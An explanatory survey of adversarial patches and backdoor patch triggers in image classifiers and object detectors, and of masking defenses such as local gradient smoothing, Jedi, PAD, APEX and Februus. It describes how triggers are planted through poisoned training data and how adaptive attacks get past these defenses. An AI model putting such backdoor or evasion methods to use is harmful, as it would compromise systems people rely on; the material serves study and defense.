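# Masking defenses against adversarial patches and backdoor patch triggers in images

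## What are adversarial patches and backdoor triggers?

An image classifier takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. Modern classifiers are neural networks, and an attacker who controls only a small part of the picture can often choose the label. The two main methods are adversarial patches and backdoor triggers. An adversarial patch is an image region whose pixels an attacker has optimised to make an untampered model misclassify. A backdoor is behaviour that an attacker plants in a model during training, which stays hidden until a chosen pattern, the trigger, appears in the input. A patch trigger is a trigger that fits inside a small region of the image. Since adversarial patches and patch triggers both change only one region, a natural defense against either is to find that region, cover it or paint over it, and classify the picture again.

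Researchers have used stop signs to demonstrate both attacks. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) put black and white stickers on a real stop sign. They had built the classifier themselves in the standard way, without a backdoor. In every laboratory photograph and in 84.8% of the video frames shot from a moving car, it gave the sign the wrong label they had chosen. The stickers look like graffiti, but the team calculated where to place them. They first let an optimiser change any part of the sign, with a penalty that favoured few changes, to find where the classifier was weak. Then they ran it again and allowed changes only in those places.

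A backdoor trigger can be an ordinary object that nobody optimised, such as a yellow Post-it note. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained a traffic-sign detector on data that included stop signs with a yellow square added and the label changed to "speed limit". The backdoored model averaged 89.3% accuracy on clean signs, against 90.0% for a model trained only on clean data. It labelled 90.3% of the stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. When the researchers put a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office, the model classified the sign as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

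In a variant of the experiment, the attackers wanted any wrong label. The yellow note did little by itself, since the clean model still classified 82.0% of the signs carrying it correctly. The tampered model classified 1.3% correctly. *BadNets* introduced the first patch trigger in the line of work that masking defenses respond to, and Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, call it the canonical demonstration.

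### One formula, two unknowns

On the image itself the two attacks do the same thing. Write x for the clean image, p for the attacker's content, and m for a mask the size of the image that holds 1 inside the region and 0 elsewhere. The attacked image is

x′ = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ p

where ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. Inside the region the attacker's pixels replace the original ones, and outside it nothing changes. On an image of 224 × 224 pixels, a square 32 pixels wide replaces 1,024 of 50,176 pixels, or about 2%.

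*Model-Contrastive Learning for Backdoor Defense* (2022) uses this formula for triggers. Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021) use it for patches in *PatchCleanser*, with the zeros and ones of the mask swapped. Researchers in the two areas were slow to draw on each other's work. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020), in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, pointed out that Neural Cleanse, a well-known method for reconstructing a hidden trigger from a model, in effect searches for the smallest adversarial patch. It also finds patterns in untampered models, though these are usually larger.

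In an adversarial patch attack, the attacker searches for p while the model stays fixed, whereas in a backdoor attack, the attacker can choose p in advance and search for weights that make the model respond to it.

Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, wrote the search for p as

p* = argmax over p of E[ log Pr(target label | A(p, x, l, t)) ]

Here A rotates or rescales the patch by t and pastes it into image x at location l, and E is the average over many images, locations and transformations. Because the average runs over images, the finished patch does not depend on the scene. They photographed a table with a banana on it, and VGG16, a standard network, classified the photo as "banana" with 97% confidence. With the printed patch on the table, the network classified it as "toaster" with 99% confidence. As a control, they pasted an ordinary picture of a toaster into images,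 which was much less effective than the optimised patches.

### What each attacker needs

The patch attacker does not interfere with training but needs knowledge of the model, since the search for p normally follows the model's gradients. Eykholt and colleagues assumed full access because someone could reverse-engineer a vehicle's software. Brown and colleagues also tried a weaker attacker, who optimises a patch on four models and uses it against a fifth they cannot access. This works, but a patch that must make an unseen model predict a particular label on any image has to be considerably larger than one made for a single image and a known model.

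Not every patch is universal in Brown's sense. Xiang and colleagues assume an attacker who knows everything about the defense and can design new patch content for each image and place it anywhere. Their defender knows only a cautious upper estimate of the patch's size. But the defender has a model that no attacker has tampered with, which is an important assumption.

The backdoor attacker influences how the model is trained. In the main scenario of Gu and colleagues, a user sends a network design and training data to an outside company, which returns trained weights. The user does not fully trust the company, so she measures the model's accuracy on images she has held back and accepts it only if it reaches her target. This check misses the backdoor because her images do not contain the trigger. In a test on handwritten digits, with one bright pixel in the corner as the trigger, the backdoored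 networks' error rate on clean digits was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of the network trained without a backdoor.

In *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning*, Gao, Doan and colleagues (2020) list six ways an attacker can insert a backdoor, including outsourced training, poisoned software libraries, contaminated training data, and flipped memory bits in a model already in use. The knowledge an attacker needs depends on the method. Someone who poisons a code library may see neither the training data nor the finished model, whereas a company hired to train the model sees both and can also train it to get past a defense the company knows about.

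The trigger can have any size, shape and position. It usually works on every image, though some backdoors respond only when it appears on images of particular classes. The trigger also doesn't have to be a patch. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) implements twenty backdoor attacks and classes seven as local. The other thirteen spread the trigger over the whole image, leaving no small region to mask.

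Papers on backdoors differ widely in what the defender can access, which makes their results hard to compare. *Februus* (Doan, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe, 2019) gives the defender the model, a labelled test set and clean unlabelled images, but no information about the trigger. The defender in *Beyond Small Patches* (2026) has no access to model internals, training data or clean samples.

Gao and colleagues ask directly how a universal adversarial patch differs from a trigger. They describe the patch as a kind of "ghost" backdoor, one that exists in a clean model without anybody having put it there, and they name two differences:

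- A trigger is arbitrary and under the attacker's full control, while the content of a patch depends on the model.
- A trigger usually succeeds much more often than a universal patch, especially when the attacker wants one particular label.

The first difference follows from what the attacker solves for. The second is a tendency that depends on the allowed patch size. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov add that triggers can be far smaller, down to a single pixel in models for ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They still consider the backdoor attacker to be at a disadvantage, because he must change the model to get an effect that an adversarial patch achieves on an unmodified one.

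These differences may not seem urgent to a defender looking at one suspicious image. *SentiNet* (Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino, 2018) groups patches and triggers as "localized universal attacks" and uses one detector for both. Surveys have mostly treated them separately. Abbasi and colleagues cover backdoors, while *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2025) covers attacks on already trained models and discusses backdoors in a few sentences.

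### How a localize-and-mask defense works

A localize-and-mask defense handles one image at a time while the model is in use. For example, Februus targets backdoor triggers and Jedi targets adversarial patches. *SpaNN* (2025) sets out Jedi's steps as an algorithm.

1. Score the regions of the image. Februus computes a saliency map, a map of how much each region contributed to the model's prediction. Jedi computes a map of entropy, which is high where the pixel values are irregular.
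2. Choose a mask, usually by keeping the regions that score above a threshold. In Februus the operator sets the threshold to suit the task. Jedi derives it from the entropy of clean images, then passes what is left through a small neural network and applies another threshold.
3. Cover or repaint the masked region. Februus first puts a box of neutral colour over it, then has a generative network fill the box with plausible content. This filling is called inpainting.
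4. Classify the result with the same model. In the *SpaNN* version of Jedi, a label that differs from the original one also counts as a detected attack.

Doan and colleagues illustrate the procedure with a flower sticker in the middle of a stop sign, which makes a backdoored model classify the sign as a speed limit. The saliency map highlights the flower, Februus removes it and repaints the gap, and the model then classifies the sign correctly. The model is unchanged, but it behaves like a clean one because the trigger is gone from the image. Repainting matters too, because Doan and colleagues found that removal alone could reduce performance by as much as 10%.

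Most of the difficulty is in step 1. (Xiang and colleagues avoid it by trying masks all over the image, a method they call double masking.) The scores can use two sources of evidence.

One source of evidence for locating a patch is the image's pixels. *Local Gradients Smoothing* (2018) is based on the observation that adversarial patches concentrate high-frequency changes, meaning abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels, in one area. The defense estimates where these changes are and smooths them instead of covering them. Jedi uses entropy in a similar way. This evidence doesn't pass through the classifier, so a tampered classifier can't distort it. But it is only useful if the attacker's region looks unusual, and a plain yellow square may not.

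The other source is the model's response to the image. Chou and colleagues reason that a small region can override the rest of the picture across many different pictures only if it influences the prediction very strongly. They look for that influence with Grad-CAM, which uses gradients in the network's last layers to produce a coarse heat map for a given label, and they keep everything above 15% of the map's maximum. Februus applies Grad-CAM to triggers, and *Jujutsu* (2021) uses saliency maps against adversarial patches. A plain yellow square can stand out on such a map, but so can a harmless object that the model relies on. Backdoors add a further problem because the attacker trained the model whose response the defender is using.

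### How to measure a defense

Papers in this area often use three measures. Clean accuracy is the share of unattacked images that the model classifies correctly with the defense in place. Attack success rate is the share of attacked images that receive the label the attacker wants. Recovered accuracy, which Wu and colleagues call robust accuracy, is the share of attacked images that get their true label back with the defense in place.

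The last two are not mirror images. For example, two hypothetical defenses could process the same 100 photographs of stop signs, each with a trigger for "speed limit". One defense covers the suspect region with a large grey box, and the other repaints it.

| | "Speed limit" | "Stop" | Some other label |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 95 | 3 | 2 |
| Grey box | 4 | 61 | 35 |
| Repainting | 10 | 84 | 6 |

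The grey box has a lower attack success rate than repainting, 4% against 10%. But it leaves 39 of the 100 signs with a wrong label, because the box often hides the word on the sign along with the trigger. Its recovered accuracy is therefore 61%, against 84% for repainting, which is presumably the better defense for a passenger. A low attack success rate is not enough to show that a defense works, since one that answered "yield" to every picture would have a rate of zero.

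The two rates can add up to at most 100% if the test leaves out images whose true label is already the attacker's target. Wu and colleagues use the shortfall from 100% as a sign of how badly a defense recovers true labels. In their tests, it was smallest on a dataset with 10 classes and grew steadily on datasets with 43, 100 and 200, which makes sense because more classes mean more ways to be wrong. If the attacker will accept any wrong label, the two rates always add up to 100%.

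Clean accuracy must be tested separately, on images without an attack, because a defense will sometimes mask harmless parts of an image. If a model classifies 90 of 100 clean images correctly without the defense and 87 with it, clean accuracy with the defense is 87%, a drop of three percentage points.

Papers do not always give all three figures. The abstract of *Beyond Small Patches*, for example, gives attack success rates "as low as 1.16%" and clean accuracy "of up to 87.87%". Both are best cases, and neither measures how many attacked images regained their true labels.

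### Measured results and certificates

All of these results were measured against specific attacks. A different patch might do better, particularly in an adaptive attack, which the attacker designs with full knowledge of the defense. For instance, *Jujutsu* masks only part of the region it flags as suspicious, and its evaluation includes an attacker who optimises a patch to keep working when 50% or 75% of it is masked. Surviving such a test is good evidence of robustness, but it doesn't rule out a stronger attack.

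A certificate is a proof that a stated property holds against every attack within stated limits. For patches, Xiang and colleagues define the property as follows. Let D be the model with its defense, x a clean image and y its true label. The certificate for x establishes that

D(x′) = D(x) = y for every x′ that the attacker can make from x.

"Every" includes patches that nobody has invented yet and patches made by attackers who have read the defense's code. Certified robust accuracy is the share of labelled test images for which such a proof succeeds. On ImageNet, *PatchCleanser* has a certified robust accuracy of 62.1% against one square patch that covers 2% of the pixels and can be anywhere in the image. Its clean accuracy is 83.9%. For the 21.8% of images that make up the difference, the defended model is right when there is no attack but the proof fails, so a patch that fools the model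 may or may not exist.

The certificate does not cover patches larger than the stated size. It also cannot guarantee the result for any single picture taken in use, because the check needs the true label, which nobody has at that point. The 62.1% is an estimate of how the defense would perform on similar images. The proof also assumes that the attacker acts only after training has finished. Backdoor attackers act earlier, and in 2025 Abbasi and colleagues still listed certifiable defenses against backdoors among the field's persistent gaps.

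## Can a defense find a patch from its pixels alone?

A defense that examines only pixels can run in front of any classifier, but it needs some measurable difference between the attacker's region and ordinary image content. Researchers have tried looking for abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, high entropy, and regions that fit poorly with their surroundings. All of these signals can expose patches that weren't designed to avoid them. They have worked much less well against attackers who try to make the patch look ordinary, and a backdoor trigger can look ordinary without any such effort.

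### Local gradient smoothing

The defense in *Local Gradients Smoothing*, by Naseer, Khan and Porikli, starts by measuring how sharply the image x changes at each pixel, horizontally (a) and vertically (b):

‖∇x‖ = √( (∂x/∂a)² + (∂x/∂b)² )

This is the gradient of the picture itself, not the gradient of the network that an attacker follows when optimising a patch. The defense then rescales the values so that the smoothest pixel in the image gets 0 and the sharpest gets 1:

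g(x) = (‖∇x‖ − min) / (max − min)

Photographs are full of sharp edges, so suppressing every sharp pixel would damage the object as well as the patch. To avoid this, the defense divides g into overlapping blocks of 15 × 15 pixels and sets g to zero outside the blocks whose average is above 0.1. A straight edge one pixel wide fills 15 of the 225 pixels in a block, which gives an average of at most 0.07, so the defense leaves the edge alone. Noise fills the whole block and pushes the average above 0.1, so the defense suppresses it.

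In the last step, the defense reduces the pixel values in the flagged blocks:

T(x) = x ⊙ (1 − λ ḡ(x))

Here ḡ is the map after the block selection and λ sets the strength. The defense limits λḡ to between 0 and 1. Despite its name, the method mostly darkens noisy pixels. With λ = 2.3, a flagged pixel with a g of 0.2 keeps 54% of its value, and one with a g of 0.44 or more turns black.

The team tested it on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images with the Inception v3 network. The attack was LaVAN, which optimises a patch for one image and one position. The table gives the percentage of images classified correctly.

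| | No patch | Patch covers 2% | 3% | 4% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 75.61 | 11.00 | 2.79 | 0.78 |
| Smoothing, λ = 1.5 | 72.72 | 67.68 | 64.13 | 55.67 |
| Smoothing, λ = 2.3 | 71.05 | 70.90 | 69.84 | 69.37 |
| JPEG compression, quality 30 | 70.04 | 45.00 | 33.72 | 22.04 |

At the stronger setting, even the largest patch lowers accuracy by less than two percentage points beyond the drop the defense already causes on clean images. JPEG compression, which discards fine detail across the whole picture, has about the same clean accuracy but recovers far fewer attacked images. The patches in this test sat near the border, where they rarely covered the object. This helped every defense tested, because removing a patch usually removed nothing the classifier needed.

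Naseer and colleagues also considered an attacker who knows about the defense. They used a gradient-approximation attack, which passes the image through the defense but calculates the next change to the patch as if the defense had not changed the image. On 1,000 images with patches covering 2% of the area, the attack success rate was 88% without a defense, 73% with JPEG compression and 18% with smoothing. This was good evidence for smoothing by the standards of 2018, because researchers had developed the attack to break defenses that alter the input.

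*Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches* (Chiang, Ni and colleagues, 2020) tested the smoothing defense on the same network, allowing patches only in the corners of the image. The defense roughly matched its published accuracy against an ordinary attack, but it did not hold up against an adaptive attack that accounted for what the smoothing does to the patch.

| Patch width in pixels | 42 | 52 | 60 |
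|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under the ordinary attack | 78% | 75% | 71% |
| Accuracy under the adaptive attack | 14% | 5% | 3% |

The earlier attack probably failed because the approximation it used assumes that the defense changes the image very little, while this defense turns much of the patch black. The 18% therefore partly reflects a weak attack. The 14% could also overstate the defense's robustness, because an attacker who can put the patch anywhere has more options than one confined to the corners. Chiang and colleagues saw a similar drop, from 56% to 13%, in a defense that locates patches with saliency maps, and they turned to certified defenses to escape the cycle of defenses being broken by new attacks.

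### Jedi and the entropy of a patch

Entropy measures how unpredictable a set of values is. If a fraction pᵢ of the pixels in a window has value i, the entropy in bits is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

If all 16 pixels in a window are identical, a single value has probability 1 and the entropy is 0 bits. If half are black and half white, the entropy is 1 bit. If all 16 differ, each value has probability 1/16 and the entropy is 4 bits, the maximum for a window of this size. The arrangement of the pixels doesn't affect the entropy. A fine black-and-white checkerboard has sharp changes everywhere, which local gradient smoothing would detect, but its entropy is only 1 bit.

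In *Jedi*, Tarchoun, Ben Khalifa and colleagues (2023) compared 50 × 50 pixel squares from ordinary photographs with squares from adversarial patches. The patches' mean entropy was at least about 30% higher. The team also tracked one patch as it was optimised from a uniform square. Its entropy soon passed the average for photographs and came close to that of random noise. The entropy distributions of patches and photographs overlap, though, because some scenes are naturally busy.

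Jedi slides a window over the image, calculates the entropy at each position and keeps the positions above a threshold:

threshold = μ + (w₁ + w₂) σ

The mean μ and standard deviation σ come from the entropy of clean images. The operator sets the weight w₁ according to how much risk is acceptable, and w₂ adjusts the threshold to each image. Tarchoun and colleagues had tried fixed thresholds and found that a threshold that suited a plain scene could be wrong for a crowded one.

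The remaining map is rough and may include only parts of the patch, along with fragments of object edges. Jedi deletes small scattered clusters and passes the rest through an autoencoder, a network that learns to reconstruct complete data from incomplete data. The autoencoder has a single hidden layer of 100 units. The team trained it on masks showing likely patch shapes and positions, and it outputs a filled-in mask. Jedi then inpaints the masked area from the border inwards, giving each pixel a weighted average of known pixels nearby.

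The team counted a patch as detected if the overlap between the mask and the true patch was more than half of their combined area. Jedi found 87.2% of patches on ImageNet, 90.7% on Pascal VOC (another set of photographs) and 93.5% on CASIA, which shows people walking indoors. Local gradient smoothing found 44.5%, 34.3% and 57.3%. On INRIA, a set of outdoor pedestrian photographs, the team used patches that resemble natural objects. Jedi found 38.8% of these and smoothing found 73.1%. The average of 90% in the paper's abstract fits Jedi's first three results but not the fourth.

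On attacked ImageNet images, accuracy was 39.3% without Jedi and 64.3% with it, compared with 74.1% on clean images. The paper also reports a "recovery rate", the share of *successful* attacks that the defense undoes, which was 67% on ImageNet and up to 94% elsewhere. Unlike the recovery rate, recovered accuracy also counts images whose predictions the patch did not change. Jedi made 2.8% of the correct predictions on those images wrong.

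### Does a patch need high entropy?

An attacker who knows about Jedi would want a patch with low entropy. Tarchoun and colleagues tried to make such patches, with entropy limits of 7 and 5 bits. The optimiser cannot reduce entropy directly, so they paused it at intervals and merged similar colours in the patch until it met the limit. The resulting patches got past Jedi more often but lost most of their effect on the classifier, and the attack success rate fell from 64% to 8%.

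Jedi argues that a patch has to pack a lot of information into a small area to overrule the rest of the picture. If that is right, the defense relies on a property that the attacker can't give up. The paper acknowledges that its evidence is empirical and that a proof would take further theory. The attack used to test the idea may also have been too weak, since merging colours is a crude way to search for a good low-entropy patch, and the history of local gradient smoothing shows that a failed attack can prove very little.

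Later work on less conspicuous patches adds to the doubt. In *IAP*, Dutta and Zhang (2025) make a patch by altering the image's own pixels in ways that people hardly notice, preferring areas that already have a lot of texture. The patch may therefore differ little from its surroundings, yet it can still make the model predict a chosen label. They report that these patches get past several leading defenses. The method requires full knowledge of the model and a separate patch for every image, and it is mainly a threat where the attacker can edit the digital file.

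### Why a plain trigger can escape

A backdoor attacker does not face the trade-off between entropy and effect, because the information that produces the wrong label is in the model's weights. The trigger only has to be something the model can recognise. Gu and colleagues used a yellow square as a trigger, and it worked although it was about as simple as an image region can be.

A detector that flags any window of 16 pixels with more than 3 bits of entropy would miss a trigger that is a plain white sticker, and could flag the leaves next to it instead. Inside the sticker all 16 pixels are white, so the entropy is 0 bits. Among the leaves all 16 may differ, which gives 4 bits. A window on the boundary, with eight white pixels and eight that all differ, has 2.5 bits, so the detector misses it too. Lowering the threshold does not help, because a threshold low enough to flag the inside of the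 sticker would flag the entire picture.

Local gradient smoothing has a similar problem. The inside of the sticker has no gradient, and a straight edge does not fill enough of a block to exceed the threshold. A corner might exceed it, but then the defense would darken only part of the outline and leave the white interior unchanged.

This is a deduction from the formulas, not an experimental result. Neither *Local Gradients Smoothing* nor *Jedi* includes a test on backdoor triggers. A real sticker would also have shadows and camera noise, which raise its entropy somewhat, and some triggers have a detailed pattern that a detector could notice. But the attacker can choose a plain trigger with little or no disadvantage.

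### Comparing a region with its neighbours

Since high entropy also occurs in leaves and crowds, later defenses have tried to measure whether a region belongs where it is. Jing, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *PAD*, describe a property they call semantic independence. One piece of a brick wall gives a good idea of what the next piece looks like, whereas a jacket reveals nothing about a patch on top of it. They measure this with mutual information, the amount that knowing one region reduces uncertainty about another:

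I(A; B) = H(A) − H(A | B)

PAD slides a window over the image and averages the mutual information between the window and its four neighbours. A pasted patch has often been through different image compression from the rest of the photograph, so PAD also recompresses the image at several quality levels and measures how much each pixel changes. It adds the two resulting maps with equal weight and marks the highest 20% of values as suspicious, after removing small specks. To get precise borders, it uses Segment Anything, a general-purpose model that outlines objects, and blacks out any outlined region that lies more than half inside the suspicious area.

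None of this requires examples of patches. The compression evidence was the more useful of the two in most of the team's digital tests, but it was the less useful with printed patches, because a camera records the patch and the scene together and compresses them in the same way.

*PatchBlock* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2026) treats finding a patch as outlier detection. It cuts the image into overlapping chunks 50 pixels wide and computes the mutual information between each chunk and its neighbours. An isolation forest then repeatedly splits the collection of chunks and marks as outliers those that end up alone after only a few splits. PatchBlock simplifies these chunks mathematically instead of covering them. The simplified chunks keep 85% to 90% of their information, but the change is apparently enough to disable a patch.

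The defense raised the accuracy of ResNet-50, a standard network, on attacked ImageNet images from 3.0% to 68.7%. The same model reached 79.5% on images without a patch. In the team's comparison, local gradient smoothing reached 53.9% with the same network and attack. The defense took 0.07 seconds per image on a laptop processor and about 0.32 seconds on a small embedded computer.

Jing and colleagues argue that a patch shares little information with its surroundings, but Chattopadhyay and colleagues measured abnormally high mutual information in chunks that overlap a patch. The printed formula for PAD, Jing and colleagues' defense, also keeps the windows with the highest values, which contradicts their argument unless the code reverses the scale.

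The disagreement probably comes from how the defenses estimate mutual information. Suppose two unrelated windows each have 16 pixels with 16 different values, and the pixels are paired by position. Each window has 4 bits of entropy, and so does the set of pairs, since all 16 pairs differ. The estimated mutual information, H(A) + H(B) − H(A, B), is therefore 4 + 4 − 4 = 4 bits. This is the maximum, even though the windows are unrelated, because 16 pairs are too few to show that the values are unrelated. Larger windows reduce the problem but don't remove it, because a 50-by-50-pixel chunk has only 2,500 pairs, while two grey values can combine in 65,536 ways. These detectors may therefore be partly measuring entropy.

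A perfectly uniform window, such as one covered by the white sticker, shares 0 bits of mutual information with its neighbours, because mutual information cannot exceed the entropy of either region. A detector that flags high values will therefore miss the sticker, while one that flags low values will catch it but also flag clear skies and painted walls. An isolation forest has a better chance in principle, because a plain chunk can be an outlier in a busy picture, but a small trigger would occupy only part of a chunk. Neither team tested its method on triggers.

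### Zero-shot detection in 2026

Another approach is to train a network on examples of patches. Segment and Complete (SAC) uses a trained segmentation network. Dutta and Zhang describe PatchZero as combining pixel-level detection with adversarial training, or training on attacked images. These defenses are weaker against unfamiliar patches. When Jing and colleagues tested SAC, it located every patch made of the kind of noise it had trained on, but for five of six natural-looking designs it located under 2% of the patches.

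Zero-shot methods avoid this by using no patch examples. PAD is one, and *Adversarial Patch EXterminator* (Wang, Ni and colleagues, USENIX Security 2026) presents a more recent one, APEX. It is designed to protect object detectors, models that draw a box around each object and label it, against attacks that hide people from them.

A small patch can have little effect on the statistics of a large image, so APEX first crops the image. It uses every box that the object detector marks as possibly containing a person, even at a confidence of only 0.1, on the reasoning that a patch may lower the detector's confidence but rarely removes all of it. Within each box, APEX blurs the image and computes a map of mutual information, giving more weight to areas with high entropy. A second map marks places where edges change direction or strength abruptly. APEX combines the maps, outlines the suspect regions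 with Segment Anything, and repaints them with the inpainting network LaMa.

Because of the cropping, APEX depends partly on the protected model and no longer works from pixels alone. If a backdoored detector drew no box around a person with a trigger, APEX would have nothing to crop. But its edge map might respond to the outline of a plain sticker, as it might to the outline of any other sign. Wang and colleagues tested only adversarial patches, so both possibilities are open.

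### Current numbers and remaining failures

Most recent results are for person detectors and do not transfer directly to classifiers. Researchers usually report average precision, a score out of 100 that combines how many people the model finds with how many of its boxes are right.

*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compares existing defenses using 13 attacks and 11 detectors. This benchmark is especially useful because teams that propose a defense tend to find that their own works best. NutNet, which uses a generative model to tell patches from ordinary image content, had the highest mean score in the paper's table.

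| Defense | Mean average precision | Lowest result | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.7 | – | – |
| Jedi | 58.9 | 19.0 | 3.4 |
| Local gradient smoothing | 71.6 | 29.6 | 0.8 |
| PAD | 76.1 | 41.0 | about 30 |
| NutNet | 76.5 | 55.8 | 0.07 |

Local gradient smoothing does surprisingly well in this table, five years after Chiang and colleagues broke it. The attacks tested here target the object detector and ignore the defense, so an old defense can look strong even if an attacker who knew about it could easily defeat it. In separate tests, Zheng and colleagues found that adaptive attacks can get past existing defenses to a substantial degree, though defenses with complex or random components, or ones based on properties common to all patches, resisted them relatively well.

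The benchmark also suggests that a defense can succeed without locating the patch exactly. NAPGuard, a trained patch detector, drew the most accurate masks, but NutNet protected the model better with masks of average accuracy. Presumably a mask with the wrong outline is good enough if it disables the patch. Zheng and colleagues attribute the difficulty of natural-looking patches to how their content is distributed, not to whether they contain high frequencies, the property local gradient smoothing depends on.

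APEX appeared after this benchmark, so its figures come from its own paper. With the YOLOv3 detector and natural-looking patches shaped like flowers and similar objects, average precision was 15.7 without a defense, 51.2 with Jedi, 60.2 with PAD and 76.8 with APEX. APEX's lead over PAD is much smaller for noisy patches, at 90.2 against 88.2 for one widely used design, and PAD or SAC scores higher in a few combinations. With printed patches three metres from the camera, APEX reduced the attack success rate from 23.4% to 1.9%, and Jedi reduced it to 2.1%. The older method was therefore nearly as good in the setting closest to real use, though these attacks were weak even without a defense.

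The remaining failures are substantial:

- APEX located 82% of the noisy patches in one test but only 62% of the flower-like ones. Jedi located 6% of the latter.
- It takes about 7 to 9 seconds per image on one high-end graphics card, and still 1.2 seconds on eight. A moving car could not wait that long.
- On abstract paintings, where brushwork resembles a patch, the false positive rate was 27.5%. Very dark scenes, blurred infrared images and patches shaped like a person also caused errors.

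There is less evidence about attackers who know the defense than about those who don't. Chattopadhyay and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the defense, but they report results only for standard attacks. Wang and colleagues built three adaptive attacks, which aimed to suppress the candidate boxes, make the patch statistically similar to the background, or do both. These attacks lowered average precision with APEX only slightly. But the similarity attack matched only the average colour and the spread of colours, a rough substitute for the mutual information that APEX computes. A patch can match both and still have an unusual texture, so a closer imitation of the background might lower precision considerably more.

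## Can a defense find a trigger from the model's reactions?

A plain yellow sticker has no unusual texture for a pixel-based defense to detect, but it must change the model's prediction to work as a trigger. Several defenses look for that change. Some trace the prediction back through the network to the part of the image that produced it. Others, which don't use the model's internals, repaint parts of the image and check whether the label changes. Both approaches have removed small triggers well in published tests. They are less effective against triggers that work only on certain images, and they do little against triggers that cover the whole picture.

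### Tracing a prediction with Grad-CAM

In a picture of a stop sign with a trigger for "speed limit", nearly everything is evidence for "stop". If the model still predicts "speed limit", the support for that label must come from the trigger. Doan and colleagues treat the trigger's strong influence as the attack's weakness, because it reveals where the trigger is.

Grad-CAM measures that influence in the network's last convolutional layer. The layer produces many small grids of numbers, or feature maps. Each map responds to some kind of pattern, and a position in the grid corresponds roughly to a position in the image. For a label with score y, Grad-CAM first gives each feature map aᵢ a weight:

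αᵢ = average of ∂y/∂aᵢ over all grid positions

The weight is positive if a stronger response in that map would raise the label's score, and negative if it would lower it. Grad-CAM then adds up the weighted maps:

heat map = ReLU( Σᵢ αᵢ aᵢ )

ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so only regions that support the label remain.

For example, a layer might have two feature maps on a 2 × 2 grid. One responds to yellow squares and is 4 at the bottom right, where the sticker is, and 0 elsewhere. The other responds to parts of a stop sign and is 0 at the bottom right and 3 elsewhere. If the weights for "speed limit" are 0.5 and −0.2, the heat map is 2 at the bottom right. The other cells come to −0.6, which ReLU turns into 0. If the weights for "stop" are −0.3 and 0.4, the heat map is 0 on the sticker and 1.2 in the other three cells. Each heat map is therefore specific to one label, and the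 defense computes it for the label that the model predicted.

The map is too coarse to trace a sticker's outline, but it can show roughly where the sticker is. In a standard ResNet, the last grid for an image 224 pixels wide has 7 × 7 cells, so each cell corresponds to a square 32 pixels wide.

### Februus

Februus rescales the heat map to run from 0 to 1 and removes the region above a threshold. Doan and colleagues choose the threshold once for each task, using only clean images. They pick the one that removes the largest region while lowering accuracy by less than 2% after repainting. The chosen thresholds were between 0.5 and 0.8.

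A generative network then fills the gap. It is trained on pictures with grey boxes of random size in random places, alongside two other networks that learn to distinguish its output from real photographs. One receives the whole picture and the other only the filled region, so the filling has to fit the scene and also look realistic up close.

Doan and colleagues tested their defense on four image collections. The triggers were a flower, a Post-it note, and a flag or tattoo on pictures of people. The table gives percentages.

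| Images | Attack success, before → after | Recovered accuracy | Clean accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 kinds of object) | 100 → 0.25 | 90.08 | 90.79 → 90.18 |
| German traffic signs | 100 → 0.00 | 96.64 | 96.78 → 95.13 |
| Belgian traffic signs | 100 → 0.12 | 96.98 | 97.04 → 95.60 |
| Faces of 170 people | 100 → 0.00 | 91.78 | 91.86 → 91.79 |

On traffic signs, Februus did slightly more harm to clean images than to attacked ones, probably because it always removes the region that most influences the model's prediction. In an attacked image that region is the trigger, which the model doesn't need, but in a clean image it is part of the sign.

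The results were weaker for a backdoor that responds only to certain people. The team trained a face recogniser in which the trigger was meant to work for 50 of the 170 identities. Februus reduced the attack success rate for those 50 from 97.95% to 15.24%, with a recovered accuracy of 83.61%. Here the prediction depends on the trigger and the face together, so the heat map may be split between them. Removing more of each image could have lowered the attack success rate further, but it would also have reduced accuracy somewhat.

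Februus is also fast, at 6 to 30 milliseconds per image. Doan and colleagues measured about 23 seconds for SentiNet on the same task.

### Pasting the region onto other images

SentiNet takes so long because it checks whether the salient region is an attack. A clean picture of a dog also has a salient region, usually the dog's face. Chou and colleagues designed the check for both adversarial patches and triggers, since both should still work when moved to another picture.

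According to *Jujutsu*, SentiNet first finds other classes the model might assign to the image, and removes from the main class's saliency map any regions it shares with theirs. It pastes the remaining region onto 100 new images and counts how many the model misclassifies. Then it repeats the test with the region's content replaced by a meaningless pattern, such as random noise. This control is needed because a large region could cause mistakes just by covering the objects underneath, in which case the noise would cause them too. SentiNet compares both results with those for clean images to decide whether there is an attack, but it does not restore the true label.

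*Jujutsu* uses a simpler version of the test against adversarial patches, and adds a repair step:

1. It computes a saliency map from the gradients at the input pixels, averaged over several noisy copies of the image. It then smooths the map, because a patch is influential over a whole area while natural features often produce isolated peaks.
2. It draws a box around the highest point, covering about 20% of the image.
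3. It pastes the contents of the box onto two other images, in the places that matter least to their own predictions. If both images take on the original image's label, it suspects an attack.
4. It repaints the box with a generative network and classifies the image again. If the label stays the same, it treats the suspicion as a false alarm.

Step 4 is necessary because a harmless region can pass the pasting test. In one example, the box contained an entire Chihuahua, and pasting it into another image made the model label that image "Chihuahua" too. Repainting half the pixels in the box left enough of the dog for the model to recognise it, which showed that no patch was responsible. This step lowered the average false alarm rate across four datasets from 3.3% to 0.7%, even when it repainted the whole box.

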